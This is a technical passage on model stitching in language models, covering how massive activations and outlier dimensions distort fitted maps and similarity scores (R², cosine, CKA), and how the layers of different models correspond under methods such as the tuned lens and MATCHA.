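The architecture does not require massive activations to sit in single dimensions, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves a pre-norm model's predictions unchanged. A random rotation of Llama 2 7B would spread a value of 2,622 over all 4,096 dimensions, typically adding about 2,622/√4,096, or 41, to the size of each. The token's vector would still be unusually long, but no single number would stand out. Some methods for storing models at low precision use rotations to spread out large values in this way.

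A model has a privileged basis if it treats some axes differently from others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect that trained transformers get theirs from Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so its steps depend on the choice of axes.

Suppose the first gradient for two parameters is (4, 3). Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, 1), because it divides each entry by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.8, 0.6) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases. This example shows how Adam can make the choice of axes matter, but not why only a few dimensions become extreme. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, Kaul and colleagues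 (2024) also blame adaptive optimizers and propose a variant called OrthoAdam.

Other training settings change how large the activations become. Training without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, raised the largest activation in the 7B experiments from 3,818 to 12,275. But weight decay shrinks weights equally in every direction, so it cannot explain why the large activations line up with particular axes.

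The learned gains may also have an influence, because each gain scales one axis. In Llama 2 13B, dimension 2100 has both massive activations and an abnormal gain, and setting that gain to zero severely damages the model. However, the abnormal gain may be a result of the massive activations rather than their cause.

Massive activations in the same dimension can also be evidence that two models share an origin. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have them in dimension 2070, so Sun, Chen and colleagues infer that Mixtral may have started from Mistral's weights. If it did, the two models may still share much of their coordinate system.

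## How scale, outliers and normalization affect a fitted map

Very large activations can make a stitch look far more or far less accurate than it is. Whether they also damage the stitch itself depends on how researchers fit it and prepare the data.

### Four ways to fit a map

To fit a stitch, researchers run the same text through both models. For each token, they record the front model's vector x and the back model's vector y, then choose a map that turns x into y. The common methods for choosing this map minimize different quantities.

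| Method | What it minimizes | What affects it most |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Σ‖Px + b − y‖² + λ‖P‖² | Scale of the front model's dimensions |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Σ‖Qx − y‖² for centered vectors, where Q is a rotation or reflection | High-variance dimensions, differences in length |
| Gradient descent on squared error | Σ‖Px + b − y‖², in small steps | Very large values in either model |
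| Training on next-token loss | Cross-entropy loss of the stitched model | Whatever the later layers respond to |

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights, and it has an exact solution. If X and Y hold the centered vectors of the two models, one token per row, then

Pᵀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Each dimension of the back model gets its own weights, independently of the others, so an extreme dimension there can't spoil the fit elsewhere. Extreme values in the front model can, if the penalty depends on the overall scale of the inputs. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, use a fixed penalty of 10⁻⁴. Kotama and colleagues set theirs to 0.001 times the average sum of squares of an input dimension.

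Orthogonal Procrustes requires two streams of equal width. If the rows of X and Y are vectors from the two streams, the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the rotation UVᵀ. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses this method to move one classifier's output layer into another's coordinates, and also corrects the constant term for the difference between the two means.

A rotation can't correct a difference in length. *StateBridge* (2026) rotates a model's final states towards the space of input embeddings so that another model can take them as input. In Qwen3-4B, the final states are on average about 140 times as long as the embeddings, so the method has to adjust the vectors after rotating them.

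Chen and colleagues train maps in both directions at once, using gradient descent on the squared error of raw activations. They add a penalty when mapping a vector there and back doesn't return the original. They found squared error sufficient, whereas training on next-token loss would have required backpropagating through the later layers of both models. They also cap the length of each gradient, so one huge error can determine most of a training step. They leave out special tokens, which removes some of the largest values.

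Next-token loss measures how well a stitched model predicts text, which is the purpose of the stitch, but a map trained on it can achieve a low loss with vectors unlike any the back model normally receives. Kotama and colleagues cite two studies that criticize this kind of training. Smith and colleagues trained stitches that worked between networks for different tasks, even between images and birdsong, and from randomly generated clusters of vectors. Balogh and Jelasity found that this training makes distant layers appear similar, and that matching activations directly is a better compromise. Direct matching can also mislead, because Smith and colleagues obtained apparent matches with it too.

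### How one dimension can decide the score

Suppose the back model has a width of 1,536, like Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one dimension, one token in 100 has the value 8,000 and all other tokens have 0. Each of the other 1,535 dimensions has variance 1. The variance of the first dimension is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000² = 633,600, while the variances of all the others add up to 1,535.

| What the map predicts | R² |
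|---|---|
| Only the spike, and the mean everywhere else | 0.9976 |
| The spike and half of the ordinary variance | 0.9988 |
| Everything exactly, except that the spike is 1% too low | 0.9999 |
| Everything exactly, except that the spike is 10% too low | 0.9899 |

The first map scores higher than the last one, even though it loses all the ordinary content that the last one keeps. A 1% error on a spike token is 80, and its square, 6,400, is over four times the total ordinary variance.

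The score also depends on the length of the test texts. If the spike occurs only at the first token and the texts are 512 tokens long instead of 100, the spike-only map scores 0.988.

Real activations can be nearly as lopsided. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions account for 90% or even 95% of the variance. They link this to outlier dimensions, which have unusually large values.

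With least squares, a spike in the back model distorts the score but not the fit of the other dimensions. A spike in the front model can affect the fit. If the front model's activations had the distribution in the example, the penalty rule of Kotama and colleagues would shrink the weights of ordinary, uncorrelated dimensions by about 29%. They avoid this by first giving all dimensions equal variance, which reduces the shrinkage to 0.1%.

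### Cosine similarity and CKA

Cosine similarity has the same weakness. It is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Any two spike tokens in the example have a cosine above 0.9999, whatever their other 1,535 values are.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens in four older models. In one layer of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. In the final layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.89, and three dimensions contributed 97% of it.

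They then removed the dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity and checked whether the same pairs of tokens still counted as similar. In XLNet's final layer, cosines computed without one dimension explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. But setting the final layer's dominant dimensions to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, so the dimensions that determine the similarity score can have almost no effect on the output.

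In multilingual models, outlier dimensions make it harder to match sentences with their translations. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, found that random sentence pairs in a middle layer of XLM-R had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and that a single dimension contributed 0.77 of it. Removing that dimension made correct translations easier to distinguish from the other candidates.

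Linear CKA is even more sensitive to large dimensions. For centered activations it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The entries are already proportional to variances and covariances, and CKA squares them again. If two models have the spike from the example at the same tokens but unrelated ordinary content, their CKA is above 0.99999. If they have identical ordinary content but only one has the spike, it is 0.00006, even though a linear map can predict the model without the spike perfectly from the other.

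Kotama and colleagues report a milder case of such a contradiction. For layers at the same depth in their two models, the raw activations had an average CKA of 0.05, while linear maps between the layers had an average R² of 0.87 on the data used to fit them. Dimensions with large values in one model but not the other could explain this, but the researchers did not test that.

### A component common to every token

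A large constant component also raises similarity scores. Kotama and colleagues trained an adapter that maps both models' activations into a shared space. The resulting vectors for matching tokens had a correlation of 0.965, which fell to 0.901 when each dimension's mean over all tokens was subtracted.

To see where the difference comes from, split each vector into a part that is the same for every token and a part that varies. Let f be the varying part's share of the squared length, and assume that f is equal in both models and that the constant parts point the same way. The constant parts then contribute 1 − f to the raw correlation. The varying parts contribute f times their own correlation, and the cross terms average to zero:

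raw correlation = (1 − f) + f × centered correlation

In the trained adapter, f was 0.35, so the raw correlation is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.901 = 0.965. Two sets of vectors with unrelated varying parts would still have a raw correlation of 0.65.

The formula matched the measurements to within about 0.0003 late in training, but was off by 0.066 at the start, when its assumptions presumably did not hold. Kotama and colleagues also warn that f measures variation rather than information, because noise varies too.

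### Depth, normalization and length

The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth. If each layer adds an unrelated update of equal length, the vector's squared length after layer 24 is four times that after layer 6. This doesn't matter for a stitch between one pair of layers, but if a single objective covers many layers, the same relative error counts four times as much at layer 24 as at layer 6.

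*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) avoids this by subtracting from each layer's activations their own mean and dividing by their standard deviation, each a single number computed over all tokens and dimensions. The layers then count about equally, but a spike dimension still dominates its layer as much as before. The paper also converts predictions back to the original scale before calculating the reported errors, which makes the errors hard to compare between layers.

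Normalization inside the back model creates a different mismatch. Squared error weights all dimensions equally, but the first layer after the join multiplies each normalized dimension by a learned gain. An error in a dimension with a gain of 0.1 has a tenth of the immediate effect of the same error in a dimension with a gain of 1.

Normalization also complicates the transfer of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE trained on raw activations begins with an affine map, so an affine stitch in front of it can be merged with that map into new fixed weights. If the SAE normalizes its input first, the two can't be merged, because normalization divides each translated vector by an amount that depends on its length. The vector can still be translated, normalized and encoded in sequence, but the SAE's output must be restored to the original scale before it is translated back. Chen and colleagues had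 this problem with published SAEs for GPT-2, so they trained their own on raw activations.

### What the remedies fix

The spike example shows which ways of preparing the data stop one dimension from deciding the score.

| Preparation of the back model's vectors | R² of the spike-only map |
|---|---|
| None | 0.998 |
| Subtract each dimension's mean | 0.998 |
| Divide the whole layer by one standard deviation | 0.998 |
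| Divide each token's vector by its length | 0.010 |
| Divide each dimension by its standard deviation | 0.0007 |
| Leave out the spike tokens | 0 |

Centering removes a constant offset but not a value that is large at some tokens and small at others. Timkey and van Schijndel saw this limit when they compared cosine similarities with human judgments of word similarity. Subtracting the mean improved the match in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions varied a lot. Standardization, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked best, improving the match everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Comparing ranks instead of values helped in every layer, though often less than standardization.

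Standardization has a drawback when a stitch must produce vectors on the original scale, because small standardized errors can become large. In the example, the spike dimension has a standard deviation of 796, so a standardized error of 0.1 at an ordinary token becomes an error of 80, while the rest of the vector is only about 39 long. The back model's next normalization would then shrink the ordinary content to 44% of its proper size. Standardizing the target does not make a least-squares fit worse, because least squares fits each dimension separately anyway. The risk is greater for an adapter trained by gradient descent, because training may do little to reduce the error in one dimension out of 1,536.

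Dividing each vector by its length gives all tokens equal weight. *ICA Lens* (2026) did this before an independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the activations. The number of layers that met the paper's strict acceptance criterion rose from 2 to between 6 and 9, depending on the amount of data. This is evidence that normalization makes the fit more stable. However, *ICA Lens* does not stitch models, and a stitch would also have to recover the vector lengths that normalization removes.

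Leaving first tokens or special tokens out of the fit is simple, but full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations. The stitched model must still process the omitted tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect that this weakened some of their results with chat models, whose prompts contain formatting markers that the stitch was not trained on. For the first token, one could instead insert the back model's own average vector, since Llama 2 7B worked almost as well with its massive activations set to their averages.

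Preparing the data doesn't prevent overfitting. Kotama and colleagues fitted linear maps with 4,096 inputs to 22,400 tokens. In a fit of that size, even random inputs would reach an R² of about 0.18 on the tokens used for fitting. The linear maps scored between 0.62 and 0.94 on those tokens, while affine maps scored only 0.49 in one direction and 0.54 in the other on held-out tokens. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because with independent tokens it would lower the linear maps' average only from 0.87 to about 0.8. The linear maps used raw activations and the affine maps used standardized ones, so dimensions with large values may have inflated the linear maps' scores.

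A shuffled control checks whether a score depends on matching the right tokens. When Kotama and colleagues paired each vector with that of a random token, the centered correlation fell from 0.901 to 0.000. The R² of the predictions fell from 0.56 to −0.59 in one direction and from 0.59 to −0.61 in the other. R² became negative because the predictions still varied but were unrelated to their new targets. By the formula above, the raw correlation would have stayed near 0.65, so a high raw score without this control is weak evidence.

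### Conclusions that depend on the measure

Even careful measures can disagree, because they compare different things. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models with three measures. Procrustes fits a rotation, linear predictivity fits any linear map, and both score the map's predictions by correlation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlates the two lists, without fitting a map.

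On web text, RSA averaged about 0.53. When Wu and Khosla counted only pairs that were close neighbours in at least one of the models, it fell to about 0.10. The models' representations therefore match on which sentences are broadly alike but much less on finer distinctions. Part of the drop may be statistical, because distances between close neighbours vary less, so noise lowers the correlation more.

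Some conclusions changed with the measure:

- With RSA, agreement generally declined with depth. With the two fitted maps, agreement on the general sample rose through the middle layers.
- Scrambling the words of a sentence in one model reduced RSA from 0.47 to 0.22, but had a smaller effect on the fitted maps.
- For sets of sentences from a shared context, RSA was close to its overall level, while the fitted maps scored well below theirs.

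Other findings held for all three measures. Agreement was lowest for sentences that shared only their grammatical form. It also dropped sharply when one model received sentences with changed negation, but hardly at all when subject and object were swapped. A claim about which depth is best for a stitch therefore needs support from more than one measure, while the finding about negation is more reliable.

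In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied whether models represent different languages in the same way, and they show how anisotropy can make a measure fail outright. Anisotropic vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even random pairs have a high cosine similarity.

One measure counts how many tokens fit another language's pattern better than their own, and a high score suggests that the languages share a representation. It first discards all but the directions that account for 98% of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, the measure reached 0.90 at a layer where only two directions were left. The score was high because the method had discarded the information that distinguishes the languages. A probe on such pairs of directions could identify the language only at chance level, while a probe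 on the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time.

CKA failed differently, staying between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, including some trained almost entirely on English. Its rank correlation with how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages was only 0.14. A measure based on nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.90, and centering changed its scores by just 0.003 on average. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting any such score with the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance and the average cosine of random pairs.

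They compared languages within one model, so applying their findings to stitching is an inference. SVCCA, which Chen and colleagues use to choose the layers they join, could have the same weakness because it also starts by keeping the directions with the most variance.

### Effects on a working model

Most of this evidence is about scores rather than how well a joined model works. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) measured the effect of vector length directly. They scaled the target vectors to length 1, then fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The predictions had a cosine of 0.97 with their targets and an R² of 0.88. Both models then received 396 questions that required combining several facts, and the larger model continued from the translated vectors.

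| What Pythia-410M received at layer 16 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own vectors | 8.8% |
| Its own vectors plus a small translated one | 9.3% |
| Translated vectors | 0.3% |
| Translated vectors, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Translated vectors from other questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with about 68.7 for the model's own. Correcting this eightyfold difference raised accuracy by only half a point, so length was not the main problem. The small gain in the second row was not statistically significant. Feeding the model's own vectors through the same replacement procedure left accuracy at 8.8%, which rules out a fault in the procedure.

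A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error about 23% as long as the vector, or nearly 16 on a vector of length 68.7. Part of the cosine may also come from a component that all tokens share. The first token may be another source of the problem, because Pythia models depend on massive activations there, and a slightly wrong direction could disrupt them. Replacing every vector except the first token's would test this.

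Chen and colleagues built working stitches between Pythia models from raw activations, so the failure doesn't always occur. The two studies differ in much more than normalization, so we can't conclude from them that raw activations are the better choice.

When Kotama and colleagues placed their recurrent model first, R² was nearly the same at four joining points, between 0.555 and 0.575, but accuracy on science questions ranged from 59.6% at the earliest to 47.0% at the latest. R² can therefore fail to predict which join works best, even though it is comparable across layers.

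The specific damage that spikes do to a stitch has only been inferred from the findings that spikes dominate squared error and that models fail without them. One could measure it by fitting the same stitch with and without the spike tokens, inserting the correct vectors at those tokens in both cases, and comparing the next-token loss on the rest of the text.

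## Which layers of two models correspond

A stitch connects a layer of the front model to a layer of the back model. The map between them can only translate what is in the vector it receives, so the choice of layers may matter as much as the map. The simplest case joins a middle layer of a single model to that model's own output head.

### From a middle layer to the output head

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the stream at a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalization and the output head. It works reasonably well in GPT-2 but fails in several later models, which suggests that not every layer in those models keeps its current best prediction in the format the output head uses. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction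 was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* inserts an affine map before the final normalization, with a separate matrix A and constant b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = OutputHead(norm(Ah + b))

The rest of the model stays frozen. Training starts from the identity map and minimizes the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the lens for extracting information that the model doesn't use. Each map trains on about 66 million tokens, and the evaluation uses a separate 16.4 million.

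The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models, and its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. It also removed most of the logit lens's systematic bias. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average probabilities over the vocabulary differed from the model's final averages by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. The same difference between the complete Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B models is only 0.0068 bits.

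The researchers also tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same information. They searched the stream of Pythia-410M at layer 18 for the directions with the most influence on the lens, then replaced the stream's value along each direction with its average. Directions with more influence on the lens also had more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Translation or missing computation

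Because a map is needed, the layers do not share a fixed format in the strict sense that the output head could use any layer's state unchanged. This does not show that the layers use different formats, because the lens also has to make up for the layers it skips.

A small example, without normalization, shows the difference. Suppose the stream is (2, 0) after a middle layer, a later layer copies the first number into the second dimension, and the output head uses only the second dimension. The final stream is (2, 2), which gives a score of 2, while the logit lens applied after the middle layer gives a score of 0. A matrix that adds the first number to the second turns (2, 0) into (2, 2) and corrects the score. The later layer reads the number from the same dimension in which the middle layer left it, so the matrix is performing part of the skipped computation rather than correcting for a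 change of format. The constant b can similarly supply the average of the updates that the skipped layers would have added.

Using one layer's lens at another layer tests more directly whether the two layers share a format. In Pythia-12B, using a lens at a nearby layer usually raised the loss only modestly, and the increase grew with the distance between the layers. Part of the increase is probably unrelated to format. A lens trained at layer 10 approximates the effect of all the layers after it, so using it at layer 15 repeats the effect of five layers that have already run.

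The penalty was larger where the streams' covariances (the patterns in which dimensions vary together) were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. The covariances diverge smoothly with depth if two outlier dimensions, which first appear at layer 4, are excluded. These dimensions also make the penalty asymmetric, because a lens trained on layers that have them does worse on layers without them than a lens transferred in the other direction. The lens may have learned to cancel large values that are then missing. These results are consistent with the stream's format changing gradually across layers, as the experiments with repeated layers also suggested.

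A lens trained on one model can also work on a closely related one. The researchers trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it in Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's own predictions was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly. Layers with the same index therefore still correspond after fine-tuning. They may not correspond in separately trained models, particularly when the models differ in depth.

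### From a shallower to a deeper model

Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a linear map from every point in the smaller model's residual stream to every point in the larger one's. Training these maps, well over a thousand of them, took 80 GPU-days. The models share a tokenizer. The researchers chose a pair they believed to be independently trained, because a small model distilled from the large one would resemble it for that reason alone.

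The score for each pair of layers is the relative error, the length of the prediction error divided by the length of the larger model's actual vector:

‖h₁₄B − f(h₁.₅B)‖ / ‖h₁₄B‖

Unlike R², this error measure improves when a map predicts a component that is the same for every token. If such a component makes up 65% of the squared length, a constant prediction reduces the error from 1 to about √0.35, or 0.59. The measure is therefore better for comparing pairs of layers than for judging a single map. The description of the experiment doesn't identify the text used to fit the maps or a separate test set, which is another reason not to rely on the absolute values.

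The errors formed a clear diagonal, with the best fits between layers at the same relative depth, though some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. Layer 14 of the small model, for instance, would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one than one that performs entirely new computations. They note that the finding is based on a single pair of models.

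### What the diagonal is evidence for

The two models must correspond to some extent at their first and last layers, because both streams begin as a representation of the current token and end as a prediction of the next one. If the models had nothing in common in between, good fits would appear only in those two corners of the grid of layer pairs, so an unbroken diagonal is evidence that the middle layers correspond too.

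The diagonal pattern also gives evidence about whether layers remove information. Suppose both models write the same 12 pieces of information in the same order, the small one in 12 layers and the large one in 24, and neither removes any. Layer 6 of the small model then holds half of what the large model's last layer holds, so it predicts that layer poorly. But layer 12 of the small model holds all 12 pieces, and a linear map could pick out the six present at layer 12 of the large model. Late layers of the small model would therefore predict all the earlier layers of the large one well, and the good fits would fill a triangle instead of a diagonal.

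A diagonal therefore suggests that information also disappears from the stream, or becomes hard to recover, at similar stages in both models. This is plausible because Csordás and colleagues also found that in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' updates point partly against the existing stream. They interpret this as erasing features. In the second half, the updates point partly in the same direction as the stream.

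Inferring similar computation from similar content is less reliable. Two models might both hold the answer to 27 + 35 at a relative depth of 0.6, though one got it by adding digits and carrying, and the other by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. A linear map between their residual streams could still be perfect at that depth.

Csordás and colleagues argue that new computation in the deeper model should be hard to predict from the shallow model, so the number of predictable layers should be about the same as the number of layers in the shallow model. This test would detect new computation only if it occurred in separate layers. If every layer of the 14B model did a little new computation alongside what the smaller model already does, all its layers would remain mostly predictable. A relative error of 0.3, for example, leaves 9% of the squared length unexplained,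 and that remainder could contain whatever makes the larger model better at predicting text. It could also consist of noise, or of facts that the smaller model has no room to store.

The test would be stricter if the maps were fitted between the layers' updates instead of between whole states, since a state contains everything earlier layers wrote. Adding a second 14B model, trained separately, would also make it stricter. If the second 14B model predicted the first no better than the 1.5B model does, there would be little evidence of anything that only the larger size makes possible.

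Liu and colleagues measured smaller turns per layer in deeper models, which also fits the idea that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers. But these smaller turns could also add up to a different computation.

### Learning the correspondence

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* introduces MATCHA, a method that jointly learns which layers of two models correspond and how to translate activations between them. The paper covers seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 16 to 36 layers and 1 to 8 billion parameters. Using each model as the source for every other model gives 42 ordered pairs.

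MATCHA splits the problem into two parts. The layer map works out, for each layer of the target model, a set of positive weights over the source model's layers that add up to 1. If the source's states are the rows of a matrix X, the weights are

α(X) = softmax(Q(XK)ᵀ / √d)

Here Q has one learned row for each target layer, K is a learned matrix, and d is the width of the rows of Q. Because X appears in the formula, the weights can differ from prompt to prompt. The feature map then translates the weighted averages αX into the target's coordinates:

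Z = αXW

prediction = Z + FeedForward(Z)

W is a learned matrix and FeedForward is a small nonlinear network. The same feature map applies to every layer, and training minimizes the squared error over all layers at once.

The main comparison uses the same feature map but a fixed layer map, in which each target layer receives only the source layer at the same relative depth. Recall in the table is the share of 300 test prompts for which the predicted vector was closer to the correct target vector than to any other prompt's target vector. Overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, compares neighbourhoods after the output head turns the vectors into next-token predictions.

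| Source and target | Recall, relative depth | Recall, MATCHA | Overlap, relative depth | Overlap, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth (6 pairs) | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.447 | 0.455 |
| Deeper to shallower (18) | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.411 | 0.422 |
| Shallower to deeper (18) | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.435 | 0.449 |

The learned layer map clearly makes it easier to identify the right prompt, but it hardly changes the next-token predictions from the vectors. The gains were largest between model families. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, the mean squared error was 0.073 with relative depth and 0.071 with MATCHA. From Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B, it was 1.481 with relative depth and 0.724 with MATCHA. Relative depth is a good rule within a family, consistent with the diagonal in the Qwen experiment, but it is less reliable between families.

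The nonlinear part of the feature map also matters more between families. Removing it raised the error from 0.071 to 0.077 for the first of these pairs and from 0.724 to 0.953 for the second. MATCHA's results therefore can't be taken as results for affine maps.

### Why the matches come in bands

The learned weights mostly follow the line of equal relative depth, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When the models differ in depth, the band often curves away from the line around the middle of the network. Maps involving Gemma are less distinct. The paper concludes that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many.

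Retrieval became much worse when each target layer could use only its highest-weighted source layer. This test overstates how much the restriction hurts retrieval, because the map had learned to use several layers. The relative-depth version is a fairer comparison because its feature map was trained with single layers from the start. It also did worse, though its layer pairs were fixed rather than learned.

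A band is also what one would expect if each target layer matched a single point between two source layers. Suppose the weights on the source's layers 9, 10 and 11 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Each state equals the previous one plus an update, so, leaving aside MATCHA's rescaling of each layer, the average is

h₉ + 0.8 u₁₀ + 0.3 u₁₁

where u₁₀ and u₁₁ are the updates that layers 10 and 11 add. The result resembles a stream in which layer 10 has done most of its work and layer 11 about a third. Models of different depth need such in-between points. Layer 10 of a 36-layer model has a relative depth of 0.28, which falls between layers 4 and 5 of a 16-layer model. Averaging also reduces noise, and it costs little when neighbouring states are nearly the same. Bands therefore don't show that a target layer combines work that the source spreads over several distinct stages.

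The evidence that the correspondence depends on the prompt is weaker still. Two variants trained with one fixed set of weights for all prompts did worse than the full method. But a third version, made by training the full method and then fixing its weights at their average over a validation set, had the lowest squared error in 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full method. Letting the weights vary with the prompt may therefore mainly help training. However, the averaged version failed badly in some pairs, with large differences between training runs, and the full method still had the best recall more often.

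The data also limit the conclusions, because MATCHA uses only the state at the final token of each prompt. The prompts are in chat format, so this token is probably always the same formatting marker, just before the model's answer. A stitch would have to translate the vectors at every token. MATCHA does transfer probes and steering vectors between models, but those tests don't require a complete residual stream either.

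The tuned lens needs a separate map for each layer, whereas MATCHA translates all layers with one feature map. These results are compatible because a lens has to replace the work of the skipped layers, the amount of which changes with depth, while a map between corresponding layers only has to change coordinates. If all the layers of a model share coordinates, one map should work for the whole network. A comparison with separate feature maps for each layer, fitted on plenty of data, would show how much accuracy the shared map loses.

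Command-V, the earlier method most similar to MATCHA, fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. Here, each regression had 1,536 to 4,096 inputs but only about 1,000 training prompts. A regression with more inputs than examples can fit its training data exactly and still fail on new prompts. From Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B, Command-V's test error was 49.5, compared with 0.724 for MATCHA.

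### A grid with almost no diagonal

Kotama and colleagues seem to contradict the findings above. They fitted a linear map between each layer of RWKV, a recurrent model, and each layer of Pythia, a transformer. Both models have 32 layers, which gives 1,024 pairs. Nearly every pair fitted well, with R² between 0.62 and 0.94. Pairs with the same layer index averaged 0.87, and all other pairs averaged 0.84. The same-index layer was the best match in only 3 of the 32 rows of the grid of pairs.

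These scores come from the same 22,400 tokens used to fit the maps. The resulting overfitting raises low scores more than high ones, which shrinks the differences between pairs. A pair with a true R² of 0.80 would score about 0.84, and a pair with a true R² of 0.50 would score about 0.59.

This overfitting improves predictions on the fitting data but worsens them on new text. With n independent tokens and 4,096 inputs per map, the unexplained variance is about 1/(1 − 4,096/n)² times as large on new text as on the fitting data. The table applies this factor to the two averages and ignores the small ridge penalty.

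| | Same index | Other pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, on the fitting data | 0.870 | 0.840 | 0.030 |
| New text, if all 22,400 tokens are independent | 0.805 | 0.760 | 0.045 |
| New text, if they are worth 8,000 independent ones | 0.454 | 0.328 | 0.126 |

The tokens come from 200 passages of 112 tokens each, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so they are not all independent. The figure of 8,000 is only an illustration, but it shows that nearly equal scores could mask a diagonal that would otherwise be visible. If the tokens were fully independent, overfitting would explain little of the flatness.

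Massive activations may explain more of the flatness, because these maps used raw activations. These very large values stay almost constant through the middle layers, so a layer at almost any depth could predict them equally well, and the grid would look flat whatever the other dimensions contained. The CKA scores for the same grid give some support to this explanation. The most similar Pythia layer was the first for 14 of RWKV's 32 layers and the last for another 12. Massive activations usually appear after the first layer and disappear by the last. The researchers did not test this explanation.

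Counting exact matches is also a strict test. Neighbouring states are so similar that a little noise can make layer 11 a better match than layer 10, and the count treats these near misses as failures. By chance, the same-index layer would be the best match in about one row, so three matches are weak evidence of a diagonal, but the count can't distinguish a narrow band from no pattern. The average distance between the best match and the diagonal would show the difference. There may also be a real difference between the cases, since a recurrent model and a transformer need not reach the same stage at the same depth.

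Kotama and colleagues tested affine maps on new text, with every dimension scaled to equal variance, but only between layers with the same index. Without the same test for every pair of layers, it is still unknown whether a map between layer 4 of one model and layer 28 of the other would do much worse.

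## Affine stitching between sizes within one family

A map between two residual streams can have a low error and still produce output that the second model can't use. A stricter test is to feed that output into the second model and let it finish the computation. Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2). Five of their six stitched models predicted text clearly worse than the smaller model in the pair did on its own, and the sixth matched its smaller model.

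### Two maps trained together

Call the smaller model A and the larger one B. An upward map turns A's vector into one for B, and a downward map does the reverse:

T↑(h_A) = P↑ h_A + b↑

T↓(h_B) = P↓ h_B + b↓

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' vectors for the same token at the join. Chen and colleagues train both maps at once, with a loss of four terms:

L = MSE(T↑(h_A), h_B) + MSE(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α MSE(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α MSE(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B)

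MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms measure translation error, and the last two, weighted by α, penalize the maps for failing to undo each other. Chen and colleagues report that the penalty made the stitches more faithful. They tried several values of α and used α = 1 throughout.

None of the four terms involves the next token, so a low prediction loss is better evidence here than it would be for a map trained on the task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu got maps trained on the task to work even on random clusters in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*.

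Chen and colleagues choose where to join the models by fixing a layer of A and looking for the most similar layer of B. They measure similarity with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which keeps each layer's highest-variance directions, finds the combinations of them that correlate best between the two layers, and averages those correlations.

| Pair | Join in A | Join in B | Relative depths | Stream widths |
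|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | After 3 of 6 layers | After 4 of 12 | 0.50 and 0.33 | 512 and 768 |
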